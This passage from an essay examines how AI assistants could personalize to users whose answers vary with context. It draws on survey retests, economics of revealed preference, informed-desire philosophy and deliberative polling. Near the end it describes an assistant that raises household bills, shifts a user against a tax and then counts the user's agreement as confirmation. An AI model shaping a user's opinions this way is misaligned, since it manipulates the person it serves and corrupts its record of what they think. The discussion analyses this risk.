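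### How a person's consistency limits prediction

No system can perfectly predict a person's answers if that person would answer differently when asked again. Any test of personalization therefore needs to measure how consistently each person answers the same questions.

Kirk and colleagues compared two judgements that each person made in the same trial: their ranking of the four models, and the order implied by their ratings out of 100. The two agreed on the favourite in 68.8 per cent of trials. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play each participant, using their profile and conversation transcripts. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. When it also had to hold the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3 per cent. These results are poor, but the fair comparison is with 68.8 per cent rather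 than 100. People gave both judgements within minutes, in different formats, so 68.8 per cent does not show how stable their preferences are over time.

Studies that simulate survey respondents also have the real respondents take the survey twice. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, their answers showed 79.5 per cent agreement with their original ones.

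| Prediction based on | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Their interview and their answers to other questions | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| Their own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal information improved predictions by about 12 percentage points in the study by Park and colleagues, compared with 0.13 in PRISM. This is good evidence that people differ enough to be worth learning about. The difference between the studies is that Park and colleagues had a long account of each person's life, and predicted opinions on politics, religion and family instead of reactions to short pieces of text.

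Dividing a system's accuracy by people's own consistency can make the system look better than it is. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building simulations of over 2,000 people, quotes an earlier version of this study as finding that its simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers. On the newer figures, always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent by that measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5 per cent a system closes. The best simulation without special training closes two thirds of it.

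A system can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so the person's own consistency is not strictly a ceiling. Consistency is only the accuracy of predicting that they will repeat their last answer. Suppose someone prefers one of two responses with probability 0.8. Their answers on two occasions will match 68 per cent of the time, as in the three-day retest, but a system that knew which response they leaned towards and always predicted it would be right 80 per cent of the time.

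This advantage disappears if everyone either has a settled preference or answers at random. If 36 per cent of people had completely settled preferences and the rest tossed a coin, people's two answers would also match 68 per cent of the time, and no system could do better than that. A retest rate of 68 per cent is therefore compatible with a true limit anywhere from 68 to 80 per cent. Researchers would have to ask the same people more than twice to find out where the limit lies.

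With enough responses to work out which way a user leans, an assistant could in principle predict the user better than the user's own last answer does. But some users will be hard to predict accurately whatever the assistant does. In the kidney study, the error rate of algorithms trained on individuals was about 16 percentage points higher for people with unsteady answers and priorities than for the steadiest group. An algorithm that matched every past choice of an unsteady participant would have memorized their lapses of attention as well as their views about who should get the kidney.

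## The latest answer, the average and the range as targets

An assistant with a complete record of a user's answers would still have to decide what to do when those answers conflict. Suppose a city plans to raise a local tax to keep its libraries and bus routes open, and a user discusses the plan with an assistant in six conversations. Three are about the services the city would otherwise lose, and the user favours the plan in all of them. The other three are about taxes, and the user favours the plan in only one. In the latest conversation, which is about taxes, the user opposes the plan.

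In the notation r(q, c, t), the question q is always whether the city should adopt the plan. The context c is either services or taxes, and t is the date. Let p(c) be the chance that the user favours the plan in context c, whatever the date. If we take the six answers at face value, p(services) is 1 and p(taxes) is 1/3. Personalization could then have any of four targets.

| Target | Definition | For this user |
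|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | r(q, c, t) at the most recent t | Against |
| Average | Σ w(c) · p(c), with weights w(c) that add up to 1 | 67% for, if both subjects have equal weight |
| Range | p(c) for every context c | 100% for when the subject is services, 33% when it is taxes |
| Invariant core | Positions the user takes at every c and t tried | No position on the plan |

"Range" here means the whole pattern of responses, not the distance between the highest and lowest. Six answers are too few to estimate either chance well, but the targets would still differ if the user had given six hundred answers in the same proportions.

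### The latest answer

When people change their minds, an assistant that follows their latest answer adjusts at once. If the user studied the city's accounts last week and decided that the tax was unaffordable, an assistant that still counted the four favourable answers would be acting on a view the user has given up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks whether AI systems should satisfy people's past, present or future preferences when these differ. In its example, an assistant could respect Alice's original preference for healthy food or the autonomy of "current Alice". Using the latest answer means siding with current Alice, which is how we usually treat adults who say they have reconsidered.

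The latest answer depends on what the user was talking about as well as on their views. If the last conversation had been about libraries, the assistant would have recorded "for", even though the user's views were the same. The latest answer is also a poor guide to the next one. If both subjects are equally likely to come up, an assistant that predicts the next answer from the latest one will be right only 56 per cent of the time (2/3 squared plus 1/3 squared), while one that always guesses "for" will be right 67 per cent of the time.

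Dates don't always distinguish a change of mind from a change of subject. If the three conversations about taxes were also the last three, the user may have turned against the plan over time, or may like it less whenever taxes come up. A later conversation about libraries would help, because a user who had changed their mind would probably still oppose the plan.

### The average and its weights

Averaging reduces the effect of any single accident. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a "quantifiable weak preference", and that training a model on it can be defensible. They make exceptions for people who have no preference and for variation caused by things like surface wording. With equal weights, the user in the example has a slightly weaker preference for the plan, at 67 per cent.

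But the weights don't have to be equal. If nine in ten of the user's conversations about the plan are about taxes, and the weights reflect this, the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 per cent. The user now counts as an opponent, although p(services) and p(taxes) haven't changed. The average is below half whenever services have less than a quarter of the weight.

One could weight the subjects by how often the user raises them with the assistant, but then someone who uses it mainly for tax returns would look like an opponent of public spending. Other possible weights are how often each subject comes up in the rest of the user's life and how much it matters to them. More answers would improve the estimates of p(services) and p(taxes), but no number of answers would reveal the right weights.

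Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, makes this choice explicit. In Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025), a hypothetical investigator called Smith has to decide which test prompts and raters she would accept as part of the measurement. Other investigators might accept different ones, so the theory uses a "universe score", a person's average over a chosen set of conditions, instead of a true score. The Spearman-Brown formula can show how precisely an assistant has measured that average, but not whether the assistant chose the right conditions.

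Economists have the same problem when they try to work out what is good for someone whose choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider going by what a person ordinarily chooses and ignoring the exceptions. They object that "ordinarily" can be defined in competing ways, since anyone can change the count by inventing more variations of a context. They add that a rare context may be the best one for making decisions. For example, the user may have understood the plan only in the one conversation where the assistant set out the city's budget.

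The assistant could ask the user which conversations should count. Bernheim and Rangel would object that the user's reply is another choice made in its own context, and that a user who has just paid a tax bill may say the tax conversations matter more. This is a good reason not to treat the reply as final, but the user would at least be looking at both sets of answers, which they weren't doing in any of the six conversations.

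Training an algorithm on the answers without recording their contexts still involves the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard way of learning from comparisons then ranks options by a rule called Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The mix of contexts that happens to be in the data determines how much each one counts, and the other options also affect the ranking.

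Suppose the city is also considering two tax cuts. The user prefers doing nothing to either tax cut in all six conversations, but in the two where they oppose the plan, they prefer both tax cuts to it. The plan beats each of the other three options in four of the six conversations, so it scores 67 per cent. Doing nothing beats the plan in only two conversations but beats both tax cuts in all six, so it scores 78 per cent. If every pair of options appears equally often in the data, the algorithm will therefore rank doing nothing above the plan, although the user preferred the plan in four of the six conversations.

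An average may also describe a view that the user never holds. If a user wants an extra $100 million for services when thinking about libraries, and nothing extra when thinking about taxes, the average is $50 million. The user might reject that figure in both moods, because it would mean spending $50 million without saving the libraries.

### The range

Another user might favour the plan in two out of three conversations whatever the subject. Both users average 67 per cent, but the first is firm on one subject and doubtful on the other, and only the range distinguishes them. The range also allows better predictions for the first user, since an assistant would predict "for" when the subject is services and "against" when it is taxes.

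| What the assistant predicts from | Correct if both subjects are equally common | Correct if nine in ten conversations are about taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | 56% | 52% |
| Average | 67% | 60% |
| Range | 83% | 70% |

To learn the range, an assistant needs answers from contexts that the user may rarely enter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) also point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that users choose their own subjects, and that their aims in writing a prompt can affect which response they prefer. The user may have brought up taxes because they already resented the plan, in which case talking about taxes did not cause the opposition.

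Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with two groups of raters, one judging how helpful responses were and the other how harmless. When each group rated only the kind of prompt that matched its aim, models trained on the ratings predicted that group's preferences on the other kind with just under 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing. Accuracy improved when the groups' prompts overlapped. They recommend deliberately varying what people see instead of collecting whatever feedback comes in. An assistant following this advice would have to raise the subject of libraries itself, which could change the opinion it was trying to measure.

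A system that has stored a preference may still not recognize when to apply it. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models writing to third parties leave out a user's stored preferences when social or institutional norms make them inappropriate. For example, a model should not apply a user's liking for jokes to a letter to a court. Even leading models struggled, and models that followed preferences more faithfully also misapplied them more often.

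A harder problem remains even if the assistant knows the range perfectly. Suppose the user asks for help deciding how to vote on the plan. The assistant can predict that they will say "for" after talking about libraries and probably "against" after talking about taxes, but they have only one vote. If the assistant follows the current subject, it might draft a letter supporting the plan on Monday and one opposing it on Thursday. Each letter would match what the user would have said that day, but it would depend on which subject happened to come up, just as the latest answer does. The range is a good target when each context can have its own action, such as short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk. But the city will either adopt the plan or not, and the user will live with that one result in every context.

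### The invariant core

A cautious assistant could act only on the positions that a user takes in every context it has tried. Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule of this kind. They call an option x unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice, that is, without declaring some option better than the one the person chose from the same set. (Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, no longer fully agrees with everything in this earlier work.)

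The user in the example always prefers leaving things as they are to cutting taxes, so that preference is in the core. An assistant could leave the tax cuts off a list of suggestions, but it could not recommend adopting or dropping the plan.

The core's weakness is that a single reversal removes a comparison, so trying more contexts can shrink the core but never enlarge it. If someone favours an option 90 per cent of the time and their answers are independent, the chance that all their answers agree is 53 per cent for six answers and 12 per cent for twenty. So the more answers an assistant collects from such a user, the fewer comparisons it can act on. It could ignore occasional exceptions, but then it would have to decide how to count contexts, which is the same problem as choosing the weights for an average.

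Bernheim and Rangel do allow economists to exclude choices that people made while mistaken about their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, the assistant could set aside the user's answers from the tax conversations if the user had thought at the time that the tax was ten times higher than it is. The three remaining answers all favour the plan, so all four targets would agree. An assistant that goes much further than correcting plain mistakes is aiming at a considered opinion instead.

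Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much the core leaves undecided in two sets of choices. In the first, 102 students chose between payment plans in a laboratory. The second recorded the groceries that 1,190 people living alone bought over ten years. About half of the students and all of the shoppers made choices that contradicted one another. For these people, the core narrowed decisions to an average of 1.3 options in both sets. This is more impressive for the shoppers because they had more options to begin with, although for about a fifth of them the core itself ranked options in a circle.

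This is good evidence that the core can be useful for everyday purchases, but weaker evidence about opinions, because nobody reworded the choices to see whether the answers changed. The core also settled much less for people who directly reversed themselves more often, with a correlation of −0.98 among the students and −0.75 among the shoppers. On a yes-or-no question like the city's plan, one reversal is enough to keep the core from ruling out either answer.

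### Learning what is stable and modelling the rest

In the June position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) replies to the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea accepts that they can be unstable, but says the instability is "not uniformly distributed". People's communication style, level of expertise and interests are relatively stable, while their urgency, risk tolerance and desire for detail vary with the situation, as they should. A system can learn the stable preferences, model the others as dependent on context, and track its uncertainty. Gârbacea therefore treats instability as a reason to model preferences better rather than to personalize less.

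This is a good reply for style and expertise. An English teacher does not need to be told what a clause is in either May or June, and someone in a hurry wants a shorter answer. But the reply includes no measurements of which preferences are stable, and the boundary may be less clear than it suggests, since what PRISM participants liked in a response varied a good deal between conversations.

Gârbacea also counts political ideology and moral frameworks among the values behind people's preferences, but does not say in the reply whether political and moral opinions are stable or depend on context. Elsewhere, the paper lists "value-laden topics" among those where personalization requires safeguards, such as transparency and user control. These safeguards may limit the harm from a wrong profile without establishing what a correct one would contain.

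One example in Bartels (2003), *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, tests the reply. In surveys from the mid-1980s, 20 to 25 per cent of Americans said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65 per cent said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Different people answered the two questions, but the gap means that at least 38 per cent of the public would have answered them differently, and up to 62 per cent could have given the same answer to both. So instability is uneven within politics too, and an assistant cannot tell from the subject alone whether a user's answer depends on the wording.

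Even strongly worded opinions may have exceptions. In 1996, about 40 per cent of respondents to a national survey said a woman should "always" be able to obtain an abortion by choice. A year later, 39 per cent of this group favoured a proposed ban on certain late-term abortions. Bartels admits the two positions could be consistent, for instance if another procedure were available. But an assistant that had stored the first answer as a rule would still have been wrong about many of these people's views on the ban.

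Better modelling cannot solve the problem in Bartels's last example. In 1997, Houston voters rejected a ban on affirmative action in city contracting and hiring by 55 to 45 per cent. Polls had indicated that voters would approve a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment", which would have had the same legal effect. A model that took account of the wording could have predicted both results, but Houston could have only one policy. Bartels concludes that citizens have attitudes but not preferences, and that their answers alone cannot show which wording is right. In reply, Gârbacea shows how a system could predict a person's unstable responses, but not which response it should serve.

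Gârbacea's main argument is against averaging across people, but it also applies to averaging one person's answers. If 60 per cent of people want direct answers and 40 per cent want careful caveats, Gârbacea argues, a model trained on the average will serve the minority badly. Similarly, an assistant that treats the user as a mild supporter of the plan will misjudge them in most conversations about taxes.

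### When the context is part of the preference

Some answers change with the context because the person has a steady preference about contexts. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, discuss a dinner guest who always chooses the second-largest piece of cake. Whether the guest takes a particular piece depends on what else is on the plate, but the guest follows the same rule each time. Similarly, a professor might vote for a university reform if the dean has followed the proper procedure, and against the same reform otherwise.

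Dietrich and List distinguish such cases from those in which the context only changes what a person notices. In their model, each option has many properties, the context determines which of them count, and the person chooses by a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. In one conversation the user might notice that the plan saves the library, and in another that it raises taxes, and so give different answers while the ranking stays the same. The model also lets different properties count in two contexts only if the contexts differ in some identifiable way. The subject of the conversation cannot be the whole explanation here, because the user gave different answers in conversations all about taxes. Either something else differed between them or the answers were partly random.

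To tell which conditions belong to the option itself, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. If an assistant chooses the length of a reply, the user still has to read it on a phone, so the phone is relevant to which length is better. If the city council decides on the plan, a recession would still affect life under it, but the subject of the user's last conversation would not. Someone who wants the city to spend more only in bad years has a real preference that depends on context, and an average over good and bad years would misrepresent it.

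The polite guest shows the limits of this test. Taking the largest piece is rude, but accepting it from the host isn't, so the guest's reason for avoiding it disappears when somebody else chooses. By this test, politeness would be a mere circumstance of the choice, even though the guest cares about it. The test for wording effects works better here, because the guest would accept the difference in context as a reason to answer differently. The user probably wouldn't say, "I'm for the plan on days when I've been thinking about libraries," but they might say, "I'm for it unless my other taxes have gone up this year." An assistant could store that opinion with its condition and find out about the other taxes before acting on it.

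## Considered opinions and values as targets

Some proposals would personalize an assistant to a user's considered opinions or values rather than to the answers the user has given. The assistant could try to work out what the user would think of the library tax after learning what it costs and thinking it over. Or it could find out what the user cares about in general, such as good public services or low taxes, and derive a view of the tax from that.

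### What the user would think if informed

Philosophers developed the first idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces it from the simple view that something is good for you if you desire it. This view fails when someone wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so philosophers began to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Later versions also required the person to be able to understand the information, to reason well, and to have experienced every life open to them, because some things can only be learned by living through them.

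By then the informed person may have little in common with the real one. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The mathematician could then recommend something other than mathematics for the labourer. Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts.

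Economists have a similar idea. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", such as placing fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter, that are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that these are the judgements people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, not the ones they express in the cafeteria.

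For personalization, the argument would run as follows.

1. Users' answers partly reflect ignorance, inattention and poor reasoning.
2. Users do not want an assistant to act on their mistakes.
3. Once the mistakes are gone, an opinion remains that does not depend on the context.
4. That opinion has authority for the user, even if the user has never expressed it.
5. An assistant can work out roughly what it is.
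6. So the assistant should act on that opinion when it conflicts with the user's answers.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Even Infante and colleagues, who reject the approach in general, accept that some choices are mistakes. In some energy markets, for example, companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Most of the dispute is over whether choices can also be identified as mistakes when options differ in more than price.

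### Whether an opinion remains

Economists call the removal of mistakes from preferences "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it often leaves no definite preference. In one experiment they discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and named a price at which they would sell it. The median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

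Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whichever is more prominent, and his choices depend on how the food is arranged, just as Joe's do.

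Infante and colleagues argue that to get a single answer for Joe, purification has to assume an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of ordinary psychology that distorts them. They know of no psychological basis for such an agent. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but there is no obvious reason to expect the slow kind to produce a complete set of preferences by itself, since it evolved later and mostly helps when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

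The statistician Leonard Savage provides a real case of an expert purifying his own preferences. He considered two pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Savage at first preferred the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, as many people do. These preferences contradict his own theory of rational choice, in which people maximize expected utility. If u is the utility of a prize and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

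Savage then redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he picked, so he ignored them. That left the same choice in both pairs, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched to the safer gamble in the second pair, and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. His choices would have been equally consistent with the theory if he had instead switched to the riskier gamble in the first pair.

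The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, denies that it needs an inner agent. Suppose someone wants to stay healthy, knows that sugar binges are harmful and regrets each one. We can conclude that they would choose fruit if they were rational, without believing in a second person inside them. (Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.) More generally, one could define a purified opinion as the one a person would hold after the fewest changes needed to make their beliefs, aims and preferences consistent.

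This is a good reply for the person with the sugar binges, because their regret shows which preference to drop. It doesn't help when either of two equally small changes would make someone's views consistent. Dropping either the May answer or the June one would make the 1987 teacher consistent, and the teacher regretted neither. Whatever it called the result, an assistant that chose which answer to drop would be making that choice itself.

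Infante and colleagues suggest describing what economists do more modestly, as regularization. A study of unemployment may need one home address for each person, so researchers assign one to people who have two, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Software that needs a single value for a user's view of public spending could assign one in the same way, as long as nothing later treats it as the user's real opinion.

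### Whether the informed self has authority

Even if an informed self would hold a definite opinion, the actual person might not care about it. The philosopher Connie Rosati makes this objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathize with her friends to understand fully how this makes them feel. But the person herself may lack empathy, so she may not care what her empathetic informed self wants.

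Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. Someone comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity would have to understand each life as the person living it does. Anyone changeable enough to do that would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Shemmer adds that the informed self must adjust its own wants to suit the actual person when giving advice, but Railton's account provides no standard for the adjustment. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, since benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the account is supposed to define. In Shemmer's example, an informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The converted self may sincerely want the actual person to convert too, though it would be unreasonable for the actual person to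 do so. Shemmer proposes, as a minimum condition, that advice counts only if someone the actual person has reason to trust could, in principle, see the justification for it.

Defenders have replied to Rosati. Norlin points out that both her objections are to full information, and that she might accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that personal ideals are part of what motivates people. If the tactless person would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser.

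An assistant rarely needs anything close to full information, so Rosati's second objection is less of a problem for personalization than for moral philosophy. A user deciding about the library tax needs to know what it costs and what it pays for, and can learn both without living another life. The first objection still applies. If the assistant predicts that the user would support the tax once informed, and acts on this without telling them, the user can't say that the new facts don't change their mind. The assistant could instead give them the facts and ask what they think. Railton's theory is also about a person's own good, so even a perfect account of what benefits the user wouldn't settle their view on taxes, which is partly about what is good or fair for other people.

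An informed user still answers in a particular context. In the notation r(q, c, t), the context c now includes a briefing, and someone has to choose its contents and their order. A briefing that starts with library closures may lead to a different answer from one that starts with household bills, even if both contain the same facts. Thinking for longer would not remove this effect, as the earlier example with ten considerations showed.

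Defenders of considered opinions as a target can fairly reply that some contexts are better than others, since an opinion based on the true cost of a tax is better than one based on a mistake. But this only rules out inaccurate briefings, and there may be many accurate ones. A developer could test whether order matters by giving similar users accurate briefings that present the same facts in different orders. If the users' answers agreed on average, order would be a minor worry. If not, "what users would think if informed" would have more than one answer.

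### What deliberation does

Deliberative polls come closest to testing this idea on real people. Researchers survey a representative sample, bring them together to learn about an issue and discuss it, and survey them again. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first such poll, in which 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. According to *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, the aim is to move people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Critics worry that group discussion has other effects, such as making people more alike, pushing them to extremes or letting some participants dominate.

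People do change their views at these events. *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, a review by the British charity Involve, cites a count by James Fishkin, who developed the method. Of the 58 measures of policy attitudes he counted from nine national polls, 72 per cent showed significant change.

The opinion changes that deliberation produces don't always last. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in an experiment called America in One Room. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that the event had large effects on turnout and voting behaviour almost a year later, but significant effects on policy views only in the short term. Most participants went back to their earlier positions. At a later event on electoral reform, Republican support for letting people register to vote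 online rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend, but was 38 per cent three months later. In a six-day panel on energy and climate, by contrast, opinions changed in two of five policy areas and those changes were still there after six months, according to *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*.

A return to old views doesn't prove that the weekend's views were worse, since participants may have forgotten good arguments or gone home to friends and news sources that never mention them. But an assistant that stored the opinion a user held on the Sunday evening might spend the next year acting on a view the user had since dropped.

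Predicting a considered opinion is also hard because people's opinions shift differently when they deliberate. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online deliberative polls with 6,342 and 1,529 people across 32 countries. They measured how far people kept their places relative to one another using Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. People who deliberated kept their order less well than people who only took the surveys, on 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. An assistant therefore could not estimate a user's considered opinion just by adding the average shift to their current answer.

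The reshuffling may mean that people reached new views they would hold on to, or that hearing both sides made their answers less steady. A single survey afterwards can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can a lasting change in the group's average, since the average can stay the same while individuals switch sides. Researchers would need to survey the same people at least twice after the event and compare their consistency with that of people who had not deliberated, over the same interval. The polls so far show that considered opinions are often different, and sometimes durable on average, but not that individuals hold them more steadily.

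### When thinking makes judgements worse

Deliberative polls give people new information. When people only examine their own reasons, their judgments can get worse. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. On average, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for those who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

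A later experiment by Wilson, Schooler and colleagues used people's own satisfaction as the standard, which avoids the objection that students are entitled to disagree with experts about jam. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons beforehand were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson's explanation for political attitudes probably applies here too, since it is easier to say why a poster is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with.

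Taking longer doesn't reliably help either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that systems should give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. In the kidney study, however, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over the repeated choices were slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how difficult each choice was for them. So were people who spread their attention across more of the patients' details. People who are torn probably take longer, so this doesn't show that slowness caused the inconsistency, but it does mean that a long pause may be a sign of doubt rather than of a well-considered answer.

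The stop-and-think questions in the 1987 pilot also had mixed results, and seemed to help knowledgeable people most. Together, these findings suggest that reflection is most useful when the user lacks relevant facts but could understand them. An assistant therefore has good reason to tell the user what the library tax would cost before asking for a view, but much less reason to make them explain why they prefer one of two birthday messages.

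### From opinions to values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences are only a partial solution. People can also change what they value, for example by taking up an art form in order to appreciate it. The earlier and later selves may be equally well informed, so more information cannot settle which one an AI system should serve. They propose that the system should understand people's values, meaning the evaluative concepts, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, from which people construct their preferences. Unlike a preference alone, a value provides a reason for ranking one option above another, and that reason may also apply to options the person has never considered.

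As a case for making values the target of personalization, the argument has four steps.

1. People construct particular preferences from their values.
2. Values are more stable than the preferences people construct from them.
3. A person's values settle what they should prefer on a particular question, or at least narrow it down.
4. So an assistant that serves a user's values will act more consistently, and in ways the user is more likely to endorse, than one that follows their answers.

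*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) supports the second step. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Values are the most persistent. Researchers have found that people in many cultures organize their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Values change between generations and as people age, but slowly compared with the month it took the teacher to switch sides.

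However, most of this evidence is about what whole populations have in common, and a shared set of dimensions doesn't show that each person keeps the same priorities. Researchers also tend to measure a value with several questions and an opinion with one. Averaging several answers reduces random error, so a value could look far steadier than an opinion even if each question about it were just as unreliable. A fair comparison would need to use the same number of questions for both and ask people to rank values against one another, since almost anyone will agree year after year that education matters. The PRISM participants' acceptance of their old statements about AI is weak evidence of stability for the same reason.

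### Whether values settle the question

The third step has more serious problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions as having three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate, decide. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another, and then chooses. They say the weighing depends on context and sometimes has no answer. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

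Suppose the 1987 teacher values both education and small government, and judges a bill to increase federal school funding as +3 for education and −2 for small government. If education has weight w and small government has weight 1 − w, the bill's overall score is 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2, so the teacher will support it whenever w is above 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 in May, the score is +0.5, and with a weight of 0.3 in June, it is −0.5. The teacher's answer changes even though the values and the judgements of the bill stay the same. An assistant that had recorded both values correctly would still need to choose weights to decide between supporting and opposing the bill, just as it would to average the teacher's answers.

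Values settle a question when they all favour the same option. The teacher should welcome a proposal that gives schools more of the existing money by cutting federal paperwork, and oppose one that expands the government while taking money from schools. An assistant could safely act on either conclusion, even for proposals nobody had thought of in 1987. But adding values makes such agreement rarer. If each value independently had an even chance of favouring either of two options, two values would agree half the time, three a quarter of the time and five only 6 per cent of the time. Real values overlap more than this, so the true figures are probably higher. Still, a fuller description of what a user cares about will often settle fewer questions than a short one.

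The survey evidence also suggests that people's general outlooks leave much of their specific opinions unexplained. In the study by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in answers, so even a perfect measure of it would correlate with a single answer at only about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14), or about 0.5 with the stable part of the answer. Several separate values should predict answers better than one ideological dimension, and may explain some of the lasting personal views that ideology misses. But they would have to explain most of those views before an assistant could reliably infer a user's opinions from their values.

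Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect values alone to settle every choice. They think people are usually willing to trade values off in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where it is fairly clear how much comfort is worth how much time. For harder choices, they say a good assistant should help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

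For the teacher, that help could begin by clarifying what "small government" means. The phrase might refer to total federal spending, the number of rules or interference in private life, and the teacher may never have thought of school grants as part of it. If so, the May and June answers were about different things, and the two values conflict much less than they seem. Asking whether school grants count as big government would probably reveal more than asking how much the teacher values small government.

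## When the system helps form the opinion it reads

Asking the teacher whether school grants count as big government would also give them something new to think about, which might change their view of school funding. A survey interviewer who has this effect on someone doesn't talk to them again, but an assistant may talk to the same person the next day and base its next question on their answer.

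This can produce a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant mentions household bills in a reply to the user with mixed views on the tax for libraries and buses. Reasons connected with bills are then more likely to come to mind, so the user's next answer leans against the tax. The assistant records that the user opposes it and starts the next conversation on that assumption, perhaps by working out what the user would save if the plan failed. The user agrees that this is a lot of money, and the assistant treats the agreement as confirmation. The record looks more reliable with every conversation, although the assistant's remark about bills may have prompted the user's first answer against the tax.

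Researchers sometimes influence answers on purpose, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did when they reworded a question to suit their algorithm. But a system can also help form the opinion it reads without anyone intending it to.

### An urn model of the loop

A simple model shows how a loop like this could make people who started with the same views diverge. The model assumes that answers reinforce themselves, so it isn't evidence that they do.

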